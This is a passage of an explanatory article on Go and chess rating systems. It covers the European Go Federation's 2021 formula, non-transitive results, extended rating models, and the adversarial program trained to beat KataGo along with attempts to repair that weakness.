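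The commission gave a slightly different formula in its report, -6 ln(3200 - r), and warned that the final one might change. The numbers 7 and 3300 appear in the code of Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, a software library that follows the federation's rules. The 3300 fits de Vos's forum remark in July 2020 that the new formula implied an upper limit of 13 dan, which is 3300 on the GoR scale. A limit of 3200 would be 12 dan. The choice hardly affects the predictions, since the report's version gives 57%, 63% and 75% for the three pairs in the table.

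As a rating approaches 3300, β grows without limit, so a player at 3300 would never lose to anyone rated lower. De Vos took 3300 to be roughly perfect play. Such a player could give three or four stones to a world champion and five or six to a top European. No game results come from near that level, so the limit is a convenient assumption that makes the curve fit at lower ratings.

### Ranks stretched onto Elo's scale

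The commission described the change as a switch from the Elo model to the Bradley-Terry model. This puzzled some forum members, who knew that the two are mathematically the same. De Vos (2020) replied in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* that Elo's formula is the special case in which β rises linearly with the rating. On the GoR scale, β rises along a curve.

The new formula is still a Bradley-Terry model. If we define a player's strength as

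s = (3300 - r)^(-7)

then A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B), as in Zermelo's model. We can also convert any GoR into an ordinary Elo rating:

Elo rating = constant - 2800 × log₁₀(3300 - r)

A player whose rating is half as far from the 3300 limit as an opponent's is 843 Elo points stronger and is favoured to win by 128 to 1. A 12 kyu (900) is 2,400 points from the limit, a 1 dan (2100) is 1,200 and a 7 dan (2700) is 600. A 1 dan is therefore as strongly favoured against a 12 kyu, twelve ranks below, as a 7 dan is against a 1 dan, six ranks below.

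The old formula was not a Bradley-Terry model, because it took the slope from the weaker player alone. Consider players rated 1800, 2000 and 2200:

| Pair | Old odds | New odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 against 1800 | 5.69 to 1 | 2.72 to 1 |
| 2200 against 2000 | 6.72 to 1 | 3.22 to 1 |
| The two odds multiplied | 38.2 to 1 | 8.77 to 1 |
| 2200 against 1800, from the formula | 32.4 to 1 | 8.77 to 1 |

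For three players A, B and C, the new formula, unlike the old one, makes A's odds of beating C equal to A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. This is because the difference between B's rating and 3300 cancels in the multiplication.

The two formulas in the table also differ at wide rating gaps. The 2200 player's expected score against the 1800 player fell from 97% to 90% with the change of formula.

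### Putting points back

A better curve removes one cause of deflation, but improving players would still take points from everyone else. The old system countered this with ε, set at 0.016, which lowered each player's expected score by 0.008. A 5 kyu, with a *con* of 43, therefore gained an extra 0.34 points per game. The new system adds a bonus directly:

bonus = ln(1 + e^((2300 - r)/80)) / 5

The bonus is 1.75 points per game for a 5 kyu, 0.52 for a 1 dan and almost zero for a 6 dan. It is an estimate of how much the average player improves between games, and de Vos called the mechanism "fairly crude".

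The commission let the federation decide whether to apply the changes only to new games or to recalculate old ones. Applying them only to new games would have left existing ratings unchanged, but the effect would have taken years to appear. The federation chose to recalculate. Lorenz Trippel, who managed the database, told members that strong dan players would see almost no difference, while players around 1 dan would gain 60 to 100 points and some kyu players up to 140. In his example, a 1 kyu player with a rating of 1992 became a 1 dan with a rating of 2068.

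The federation also lowered the rating floor from 20 kyu to 30 kyu. The commission called this its most controversial subject. Some teachers wanted ratings for children who had just started, while others thought reaching 20 kyu and getting a first rating was a good goal for them. The old floor made ratings inaccurate up to about 17 kyu, because an opponent listed as 20 kyu could be far weaker.

### Wrongly rated players

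De Vos fitted the new curve to observed win rates, so errors in the ratings could have distorted it. A contributor called yoyoma raised this problem in 2017, arguing that improving players are underrated, so only games between accurately rated players can reveal the true curve.

A critic raised the same objection after the launch, in the thread *New EGF algorithm implemented*. Suppose players rated 200 points below their opponents win 20% of the time. If a fifth of these games are really between equally strong players, the weaker player's true chance in the others is 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%. The critic guessed that about a fifth of players between 4 kyu and 4 dan had ratings wrong by more than 150 points.

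De Vos replied that most games come from people who play often and have settled ratings. The critic then simulated the new system and found that chance alone gives a player rated near 2000 a typical error of 44 points, and that this error had a negligible effect on the measured win rates. (The formula for random error in chess ratings, with *a* in place of 173.7, gives 43.) But the simulation covered only random error, not persistent errors such as those in the ratings of improving players who compete mostly online.

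Such players would have to be very common to explain the whole difference between the old curve and the new one. Between 1 kyu and 1 dan, the old formula predicts that the favourite wins 72% of games, and the new one predicts 64%. If the old curve were right, nearly 40% of the games at this gap would have to be between players who were really of equal strength, or the supposed underdog would really have to be one rank stronger in about 20% of them. Some games surely fit one of these descriptions, so the true curve is probably a little steeper than the new one. But errors in the opposite direction make favourites win more often, which counteracts this effect.

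Handicap games provide another check on the formulas. OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) reports that Black won 42% to 43% of the EGF's one-stone games. A one-stone handicap makes up for only half of a one-rank difference. When a 1 kyu takes Black against a 1 dan with this handicap, the new formula predicts that Black wins 43% of games, while the old one predicts 38%. Wrong ratings can distort handicap results too, and the figure isn't broken down by rank, but it fits the new formula much better.

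These games also help test whether 100 points equal one stone. In his first analysis, de Vos found that each side won close to half the games when the handicap matched the rating gap. By 2020 he thought the average error was not much more than one rank. An error of that size is large near 7 dan, where it changes a 50% chance of winning to 75% or 25%.

Another complaint came from a Romanian player called Adin, who noticed in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* that an old tournament that had earned him 109 points was worth only 59 after the recalculation. He feared that ratings would now adjust more slowly, leaving players underrated or overrated for longer.

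The arithmetic supports him. For a player rated 2000, the federation lowered *con* from 27 to 20, and the flatter curve also narrows the gap between a surprising result and the expected score. By the same reasoning as for the K-factor in chess, a rating used to take about 16 games to reflect 63% of a change in strength, and now takes about 37. One contributor estimated that the average player has ten rated games a year.

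De Vos replied that fast improvers should declare their new rank and have their ratings reset. Some national associations don't allow this, and Adin had found that most special promotions in Romania went to players who later proved overrated. De Vos saw little use for Whole-History Rating, partly because he relied on declared ranks, and it has no built-in way to handle them or handicaps. He also wanted players to be able to calculate their rating changes by hand.

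### Handicap and komi in other systems

Paul Matthews developed the algorithms for the American Go Association's current rating system around 1990, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Matthews To Retire As AGA Ratings Coordinator* (2010). The system uses a normal curve with the same width at every level. Labelle calculates that one stone is worth about 270 Elo points in this system, or an expected score of about 83%. He considers this clearly too much for weak players, and the European results support this view.

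The American system is more careful about komi. Every game record includes both the number of stones and the komi. The AGA's *Qualifications for Rated Games* makes no distinction between zero stones and one, because the komi already contains the difference. The source code of the *AGA-Ratings-Program* contains an inactive formula for the value of Black's advantage, in ranks, when there are no extra stones:

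0.580 - 0.0757 × komi

A komi of 7.5 leaves Black an advantage of 0.01 ranks, so the game is practically even. Without komi the advantage is 0.58 ranks, close to the half rank that the European formula assumes. Each point of komi is worth 0.0757 ranks, so a full rank is worth about 13 points.

American organisers set a handicap by rounding the difference between two players' ratings to the nearest whole number. Kyu ratings are negative and no ratings exist between -1 and 1, so for a game between a dan player and a kyu player they first subtract 2 from the difference. For example, a 2 dan rated 2.3 and a 1 kyu rated -1.6 differ by 3.9. Subtracting 2 leaves 1.9, which rounds to two stones.

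KGS, the Go server whose games Coulom used to test his rating method, calculates winning chances from the difference between players' ranks, using a logistic curve. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the server subtracts one rank from White for each handicap stone, adjusts for each point by which the komi differs from that of an even game, and makes the curve steeper for stronger players. Labelle converts these settings into 148 Elo points per stone from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upwards. KGS acknowledges that the value of several stones is probably not strictly proportional to their number. The Australian Go Association's rating system ignores games with more than six handicap stones, according to its *AGAGoR Ratings Overview*.

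OGS, another server, used a system based on the EGF's until 2017, when it changed to Glicko-2. OGS (2017) blamed the old system for being too slow to find a player's correct rank. The server keeps ranks and ratings separate, and since 2021 has converted one into the other with

rank = 23.15 × ln(rating / 525)

On this scale 0 is 30 kyu and 30 is 1 dan. Each rank is 4.4% wider than the one below. The result is close to the European formula for kyu players, as a comparison in *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* showed, but it makes high dan ranks much narrower:

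| System | Elo points, 12 to 11 kyu | 1 kyu to 1 dan | 6 to 7 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| KGS | 148 | 148–226 | 226 |
| EGF, old | 109 | 165 | 232 |
| EGF, 2021 | 52 | 97 | 187 |
| OGS, 2021 | 50 | 81 | 105 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the same rank can mean different strengths. OGS expected its own 1 dan to be about 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one.

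On OGS, Black wins about 43% of handicap games at most levels. The Japanese server Pandanet also found that one stone per rank slightly favours White, and changed its handicaps. It divides each rank into two steps and adjusts komi for small differences. White receives 6.5 points against an equal player and 0.5 against a player half a rank weaker. When the difference is a full rank, Black receives 5.5 points. A full rank is therefore worth 12 points on Pandanet, close to the 13 in the American formula.

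## Why one number per player requires transitive and additive results

The European Go Federation's 2021 formula makes odds multiply along a chain of players, as Elo's formula does. Suppose A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C. Each pair's odds are 1.5 to 1, so both formulas give A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, which is a score of 69%. A federation can choose a formula that makes this prediction, but A's actual score against C may be different.

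### Three claims about results

One number per player can describe results exactly only if they are orderly in a strict sense. It helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Results are transitive if we can put the players in an order without cycles, so that the higher player is the favourite in every pairing.
- They are strongly transitive if, in addition, a higher player scores at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Bigger gaps in the order then never give smaller advantages.
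- They are additive if the log-odds of A against C always equal those of A against B plus those of B against C.

Statisticians call the first two properties weak and strong stochastic transitivity, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. A's true score against C determines which of them hold in the example. The last column gives Elo's predictions if all three pairs play equally often:

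| A's true score against C | Transitive | Strongly transitive | Additive | Elo: A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | no | no | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 55% | yes | no | no | 55%, 55%, 60% |
| 69% | yes | yes | yes | 60%, 60%, 69% |
| 90% | yes | yes | no | 68%, 68%, 82% |

If A actually scores 90% against C, Elo ranks the players correctly but gets every prediction wrong by eight percentage points. Each player's predicted total is still right, as it always is once ratings have settled. For example, A averages 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 points from one game against each opponent, and Elo's predictions for A also add up to 1.5.

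### When another curve would help

Whether results are additive depends on the curve used to convert rating differences into win probabilities. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan give an example with three players who can choose only rock or scissors. They play rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. The first player beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third 70% of the time. From these two results, Elo's formula predicts that the first player will beat the third 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 90%.

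One number per player is still enough when players choose only between rock and scissors. The expected score is exactly 1/2 plus half the difference in how often the players choose rock. The Elo model is wrong here only because it uses a logistic curve instead of a straight line.

Some sets of results can't be fitted by any curve that converts rating differences into win probabilities. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a hypothetical buyer who compares four cars. The buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 in 75% of comparisons, and car 3 to car 4 in 62.5%. If each car has a single value, the gap between cars 1 and 2 must be wider than the gap between cars 3 and 4, so the gap between cars 1 and 3 must also be wider than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But the buyer prefers car 1 to car 3 in 87.5% of comparisons and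 car 2 to car 4 every time, which would require the gap between cars 2 and 4 to be the wider one.

The buyer makes these choices because a large enough difference in fuel economy settles the matter, and otherwise comfort decides. The choices are strongly transitive, yet no model with one number per car can reproduce them. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices did not fit the one-number models tested, while strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Chess results could likewise give a clear order of players but no scale on which the gaps between them add up.

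### Rock-paper-scissors

When results form a cycle, the players cannot be ranked in order of strength. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, because each wins one pairing and loses one. Elo therefore predicts 50% for every pairing, although paper beats rock every time. More games would not correct the prediction, because the three would still have equal totals.

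Elo's predictions can be less accurate than a 50% guess if the players in a cycle don't have equal numbers of favourable opponents. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and an exact copy of C joins the pool. B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo's rule rates B about 180 points above A and predicts that B wins 74% of their games, when B actually wins 1%.

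Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, a rating method that is unaffected by adding copies of a player. It finds a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, and rates each player by their average log-odds of winning against it. C and its copy share one player's weight in the mixture, so all four ratings are equal. However, a small change in the results can shift the mixture abruptly.

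### Ratings plus a cyclic remainder

We can measure how far results depart from additivity by splitting a table of log-odds in two. On the Elo scale, the method is:

1. Convert each pair's score into the rating gap that would produce it. A score of 60% gives 70.4 points, and 90% gives 381.7.
2. Give each player a rating equal to the average of their gaps against everyone in the table, counting zero against themselves. In the example with a true score of 90%, A's rating is (0 + 70.4 + 381.7)/3 = 150.7, B's is 0 and C's is -150.7.
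3. Subtract the gaps between these ratings from the gaps in step 1. What is left is the cyclic remainder.

| Pair | Gap from the score | Gap between ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70.4 | 150.7 | -80.3 |
| B over C | 70.4 | 150.7 | -80.3 |
| A over C | 381.7 | 301.4 | +80.3 |

The remainder is a small game of rock-paper-scissors, in which B has an 80-point advantage over A, C over B, and A over C. The name can mislead, because these results contain no cycle. A is the favourite against both opponents, and the remainder only makes A's advantage over B smaller and A's advantage over C larger. (Hamilton and colleagues call any table with a remainder intransitive, which is a stricter use of the word than the one here.)

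The split is a case of the Hodge decomposition, a result from geometry. It is unique, and the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original gaps. Measured by these squares, the ratings account for 88% of this table and the remainder for 12%. Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if there is no remainder, meaning the gaps around every loop of three players add up to zero. Here the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 70.4 + 70.4 - 381.7 = -240.9.

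Measured results will almost never pass this test exactly. If each pair in the example plays 100 games without draws and the true scores are 60%, 60% and 69%, chance alone typically moves the sum by about 63 points. Okahara and colleagues therefore estimate the ratings and the remainder together, and shrink the remainder towards zero unless the results clearly support it.

They also warn that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses does not recover the ratings part exactly. In the example, the averages put A 151 points above B, but Elo's rule puts A only 131 points above because it matches total scores instead of total log-odds.

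### Adding numbers to the rating

Rating players separately for openings, tactics and endgames and then taking a weighted sum still gives one number per player, so the predictions are still additive. To represent a cycle, a rating needs a term that depends on the particular opponent.

The multidimensional Elo rating, or mElo, of Balduzzi and colleagues has such a term. In its simplest version each player has a rating R and two further numbers, x and y. The formula for the expected score then uses the following gap in place of D:

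R_A - R_B + (x_A × y_B - y_A × x_B)

Each player's x and y can be plotted as a point. For example, three players with equal ratings could form a cycle in which A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. Placing A at (9, 0), B at (-4.5, 7.8) and C at (-4.5, -7.8) spaces them evenly around a circle. The extra term for A against B is then 9 × 7.8 - 0 × (-4.5) = 70.2 points, which predicts a 60% score for A. The term is the same for B against C and for C against A.

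More complicated cycles need more pairs of numbers. With enough pairs, mElo can match any table, including the part due to luck. Balduzzi and colleagues tried the simplest version on eight Go programs, some of which formed a cycle, and it matched their results better than Elo did.

### Misranking players who have a clear order

A cycle leaves Elo with no correct order to find. Bertrand and colleagues showed that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a correct one exists. In their example, A scores γ against both B and C, and B scores δ against C. If both numbers are above 50%, A is the best player and C the worst. Now let γ be 60% and δ be 95%, with all pairs playing equally often:

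| Pair | True score | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 44% |
| A against C | 60% | 76% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

Elo rates B 39 points above A, although A wins most of their games. This is again because B has the higher total score. From one game against each opponent, A averages 2γ = 1.2 points and B averages (1 - γ) + δ = 1.35. Elo rates B above A whenever 3γ is less than 1 + δ. Since δ is at most 1, this can't happen if γ is more than two-thirds.

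These results are transitive but not strongly transitive, because B does much better than A against C. Strong transitivity would rule out the mistake, because if A scores at least as well as B against everybody, A's total can't be lower than B's. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes this point about ranking by total scores. Elo ranks players in the same order as their total scores when everyone plays everyone else equally often.

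Whether Elo's ranking is wrong depends on what it is for. B would be expected to finish ahead of A in a tournament among the three, and chess tournaments award prizes for total points. But the ranking gives the wrong favourite for a match between A and B.

### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The gap that goes into the formula is

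v_A × v_B × (u_A - u_B)

If every player's consistency v is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while a less consistent player's scores are all closer to 50%. If everyone's consistency is 1, the system is ordinary Elo.

In the example, strengths of 500, 250 and 0 for A, B and C work well with consistencies of 0.14, 2 and 1. A's gap over B is 0.14 × 2 × 250 = 70 points, and over C it is 0.14 × 1 × 500 = 70, so A scores 60% against both. B's gap over C is 2 × 1 × 250 = 500 points, or 95%. (Two numbers per player can fit any three pairings, so this illustrates the idea without testing it.)

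The disc rating's formula is another way of writing mElo's extra term. With x = u × v and y = v, the gap is x_A × y_B - y_A × x_B. If each player is a point (x, y), the results are transitive when the origin lies outside the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. When the origin lies inside, the results form a cycle through all the players. The points for rock, paper and scissors surround the origin, while in ordinary Elo all the points lie on a straight line to one side of it.

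After a game, strength changes much as it does under Elo's rule. Consistency rises when a player beats someone weaker and falls when the player loses to them. Bertrand and colleagues tested the disc rating on tables of results from many games by hiding a fifth of the pairings and predicting them. On average, it predicted better than mElo with fewer numbers per player. On tables of pure noise, though, extra numbers made the predictions worse.

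### Transforming the results first

The disc rating does not always recover the order either. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, give an example with four players whose results are transitive:

| | Against player 2 | Against player 3 | Against player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 94% | 60% | 73% |
| Player 2 | – | 53% | 53% |
| Player 3 | – | – | 81% |

Player 2 is slightly better than player 3 head to head, but Elo, the ratings part of mElo and the disc rating all rank player 3 higher because player 3 does much better against the other two players.

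Their remedy is to change the results before calculating Elo ratings. Bertrand and colleagues' example, with scores of 60%, 60% and 95%, shows how it works:

1. Convert each score p into x = 2p - 1, the share of wins minus the share of losses. This turns 60% into 0.2 and 95% into 0.9.
2. Replace x with tanh(βx)/β, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. With β = 10, the two values become 0.0964 and 0.1000, equivalent to scores of 54.8% and 55.0%.
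3. Calculate Elo ratings from the new scores. A's total is now 1.096, B's is 1.002 and C's is 0.902, so the order is correct.
4. Reverse the transformation to turn the new predictions back into predictions for the original game.

Vadori and Savani prove that, for a large enough β, this recovers the order in every transitive game without ties. This works because a large β makes every advantage count almost equally, so a player's total roughly counts the opponents the player usually beats, and in a transitive game that count gives the order.

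However, the method discards most of the information about how large each advantage is. With β = 10, the predictions after step 4 are 54% for A against B, 54% for B against C and 100% for A against C, while the true figures are 60%, 95% and 60%. The order can also depend on very small differences. Without draws, a score of 53% is two standard deviations above 50% only after about 1,100 games, and if luck pushes the score below 50%, the method treats the wrong player as the favourite.

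Vadori and Savani also trained a neural network to learn suitable transformations and to represent cycles. In tables of results from Go on a 4×4 board, it identified the favourite in 97% of pairings, compared with 93% for mElo and 84% for Elo. Most of those pairings were in its training data, so the comparison is a better test of how well each method describes the results than of how well it predicts new ones.

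### Why ratings depend on who plays whom

When results are additive, every chain of opponents between A and C gives the same total rating gap, so the opponents a player meets don't affect their rating in the long run. Otherwise, different chains give different gaps, and the ratings depend on which games take place.

Suppose again that A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and A scores 90% against C. If one pair never meets, the other two pairs determine all the ratings:

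| Who plays | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 70 | 70 | 141 |
| A–C and B–C | 311 | 70 | 382 |
| A–B and A–C | 70 | 311 | 382 |
| All pairs equally often | 131 | 131 | 263 |

The players' abilities are the same in every row, but A's rating lead over B ranges from 70 to 311 points. If the results form a cycle, the choice of pairings can even decide who ranks first. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, then A ranks first when the A–C games are left out, B when the A–B games are left out, and C when the B–C games are left out.

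Hamilton and colleagues use chains like these to prove that whenever results are not additive, at least two patterns of pairings lead to different final ratings. They call the set of all possible final ratings the Elotope. The Elotope is a single point when results are additive, and it grows with the cyclic remainder.

They also prove that, for any fixed pattern of pairings that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which no rating is expected to change. This set makes the observed results most probable under the model, so Elo's rule has a definite target even when the results contain cycles. The ratings would stay roughly stable, and a federation could run the system for years without seeing anything wrong.

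The pattern of pairings has to stay fixed, however. In chess, pairings depend partly on the ratings, and Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains why ratings failed to converge in another study. Most chess players meet opponents of similar strength, so wide gaps on a rating list are largely sums of narrow ones. If favourites really score less at wide gaps than those sums imply, holding more open tournaments would also pull the ratings closer together, even if nobody played differently.

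We can't tell from this how large the remainder is in practice, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable? (2025)* finds that Elo often predicts well even where its model is wrong. Measuring the remainder directly requires a reliable score for every pair of players. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations of three players, a precise estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair, which few pairs of human players ever play, though a rough estimate took far fewer.

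## Cycles found in chess and Go

Real cycles are hard to find among human players because luck easily produces false ones. The clearest real cycle comes from Go, where researchers trained a program to exploit a particular opponent.

### Cycles that appear by chance

Suppose three equally strong players each play the other two once, with no draws. Two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles, so a quarter of such trios will produce a cycle even though no player is favoured over another. The figure stays at 25% if each pair instead plays a match of any odd number of games, because each player still has a 50% chance of winning the match.

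Apparent cycles are also common when the players have a clear order. Let A be 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, with results that follow the Elo formula exactly. A then beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 76% of the time. If each pair plays one game, a cycle can arise in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.24 = 0.098
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.76 = 0.098

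Together they make 20%. With nine games per pair, the chance of an apparent cycle is still about 6%.

A search through a large pool of players will find many cycles by chance. A hundred players form 161,700 trios, so if all are equally strong and each pair plays once, about 40,000 trios will show a cycle. A sound test must either allow for the number of trios examined or look for cycles in half of the games and check those found against the other half.

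Detecting a cycle also takes many games. Suppose each of three players truly scores 55% against the next. After 400 games per pair, 55% is two standard deviations above an even score. But a measured score falls below its true value about half the time, so all three scores would be at least two standard deviations above even in only one case out of eight. An 80% chance of detecting the cycle requires about 1,200 games per pair, and the players' strength must not change during those games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* points out that most pairs in real collections of games never meet.

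### Human chess, sorted by rating

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, got round this shortage by treating rating levels as if they were players. They drew on more than a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or 1.44 million a year. Their method was:

1. Divide the rating scale into bands.
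2. For each pair of bands, average the results of games between their members, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. Do this separately for each colour, then average the two figures so that White's advantage cancels.
3. Where there are no games, use the Elo formula's prediction instead.
4. Say that one band beats another if its average is above zero, and count the cycles of three bands.

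A second measure, Nash clustering, applies Nash averaging to the bands and groups those in the resulting mixture into the first cluster. It then removes them and repeats the calculation on the rest. If results are transitive and no two bands are exactly equal, every cluster has one member. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three, so large clusters are a sign of cycles.

Both measures were highest at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020, and also in FICS games from 2019. They fell towards both ends of the scale. Sanjaya and colleagues noticed that most players' ratings lie in the same range, and suggested that people get stuck there because they have to learn to beat many different styles.

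The method itself could produce much of this pattern. Step 4 treats an average barely above zero the same as a very large one. If two bands are 10 points apart, the higher one should score 51.4%, and they must play about 1,200 games before the typical effect of chance is as small as that advantage. Neighbouring bands will often come out in the wrong order, and each such error can create cycles. Step 3 has the opposite effect, because the Elo formula never predicts a cycle. Empty pairings are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where few people play. The method would therefore tend to find more cycles in the middle of the scale even if human chess had none. Simulating the same number of games from the Elo formula and counting the cycles would be a good check.

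We also can't learn much about individual players from rating bands. A band near 1500 contains attackers, defenders and players in between, so most differences in style average out. Three players could form a strong cycle that doesn't show up in the bands, and a cycle among three bands doesn't imply that any three of their members form one. The suggested reason for getting stuck is also doubtful, because Lichess starts newcomers at 1500 and most people are near the middle of any rating list, with or without cycles.

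*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi (Chinese chess), with most cycles at middling strength. It used just over 10,000 games from an online site. Split across 50 rating bands, those games would average about eight per pair of bands, so chance could produce apparent cycles even more easily.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, proposed the idea that both studies tested. The height of the top represents strength, and its width represents the amount of cyclic behaviour at that strength. The top is narrow at the tip because there are few ways to play very well, and narrow at the bottom because it is also hard to lose to everybody. It is wider in the middle because there are many mediocre ways to play, each good against some opponents and bad against others.

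Czarnecki and colleagues proved that enormous cycles exist in games such as Go. The proof uses players who cooperate in an odd way:

1. Give every player an identity number, and a table that says who should beat whom.
2. In the opening, each player spells out their number by the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. With 180 points available, this allows at least 2^1000 different numbers.
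3. Both players look up the result in the table, and the one who is supposed to lose does so, for instance by resigning.

Since the table of results can contain anything, it can contain a cycle of 2^1000 players. Even in tic-tac-toe, 47 players can have any table of results. The theorem shows only that the rules allow such players, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way.

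The experiments covered nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Hex, StarCraft II and Go on a 3×3 board. For most games, they used about 1,000 artificial players built from two standard search methods. These players differed in how far they searched and in the random numbers they used, and some tried to lose. The StarCraft players came from the training of AlphaStar, an AI program by DeepMind. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at medium strength. Artificial games such as Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, did not show this pattern.

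Unlike a person, a copy of a program with fixed random numbers plays the same game every time it meets the same opponent, so it repeats a lucky win in every rematch. Three equally strong copies can therefore form a cycle by chance. Perfect play is also easier to reach in small games. A program can play perfectly on a 3×3 board, and a perfect player can't be part of a cycle because nobody beats it. No program is known to be close to perfect on the full 19×19 board, so the small games are weak evidence that cycles disappear among the strongest programs there.

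### A program trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It combines a neural network, trained on games against itself, with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained to beat KataGo.

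Their attacker began with a random network and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

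The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a much stronger attack. The attacker lets KataGo take most of the board and leads it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. The researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the shape of the stones, which is unrelated to cycles of players. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture, although a person who has played for only a few months might see the danger.

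| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and that 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

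The attacker played very badly against people. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team then let the public play it on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### Three results that no rating can fit

KataGo beats strong amateurs, strong amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Luck can't explain this cycle, because each advantage is overwhelming.

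We can estimate how badly one number per player fails here. A score of 97.3% would put the attacker 623 Elo points above KataGo. By the European Go Federation's 2021 formula, a 7 dan amateur is about 1,900 Elo points above a 17 kyu, and KataGo is stronger than any 7 dan. So KataGo would have to be 623 points below the attacker and more than 1,900 points above it. Around the loop of three players, the gaps miss zero by more than 2,500 points, about ten times as much as in the earlier example where A scored 60%, 60% and 90%. (KGS and European ranks don't match exactly, but no reasonable conversion would close a gap of this size.)

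If the attacker, KataGo and people all played each other equally often, Elo would give them similar ratings, as it does for rock, paper and scissors. The attacker would rank first if it played only KataGo, and would stay at 17 kyu if it played only people. A model with extra numbers, such as mElo, could represent the cycle, but only if it were fitted to games from all three pairings.

Wang and colleagues saw their result as evidence against the narrow tip of the spinning top, since KataGo is far above human level. Whether it counts as such evidence depends on where we place the attacker. Judged by its results against people, the attacker belongs near the bottom, so the cycle connects very different levels instead of lying within one. The hypothesis could still hold for cycles within a level, but it would no longer give much reason to expect that a superhuman program beats everyone whom ordinary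 players beat.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The original attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

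### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with ring-shaped groups as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. But after more training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way the original network processes the board. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the finished program:

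| Target | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 18% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of repair | – | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

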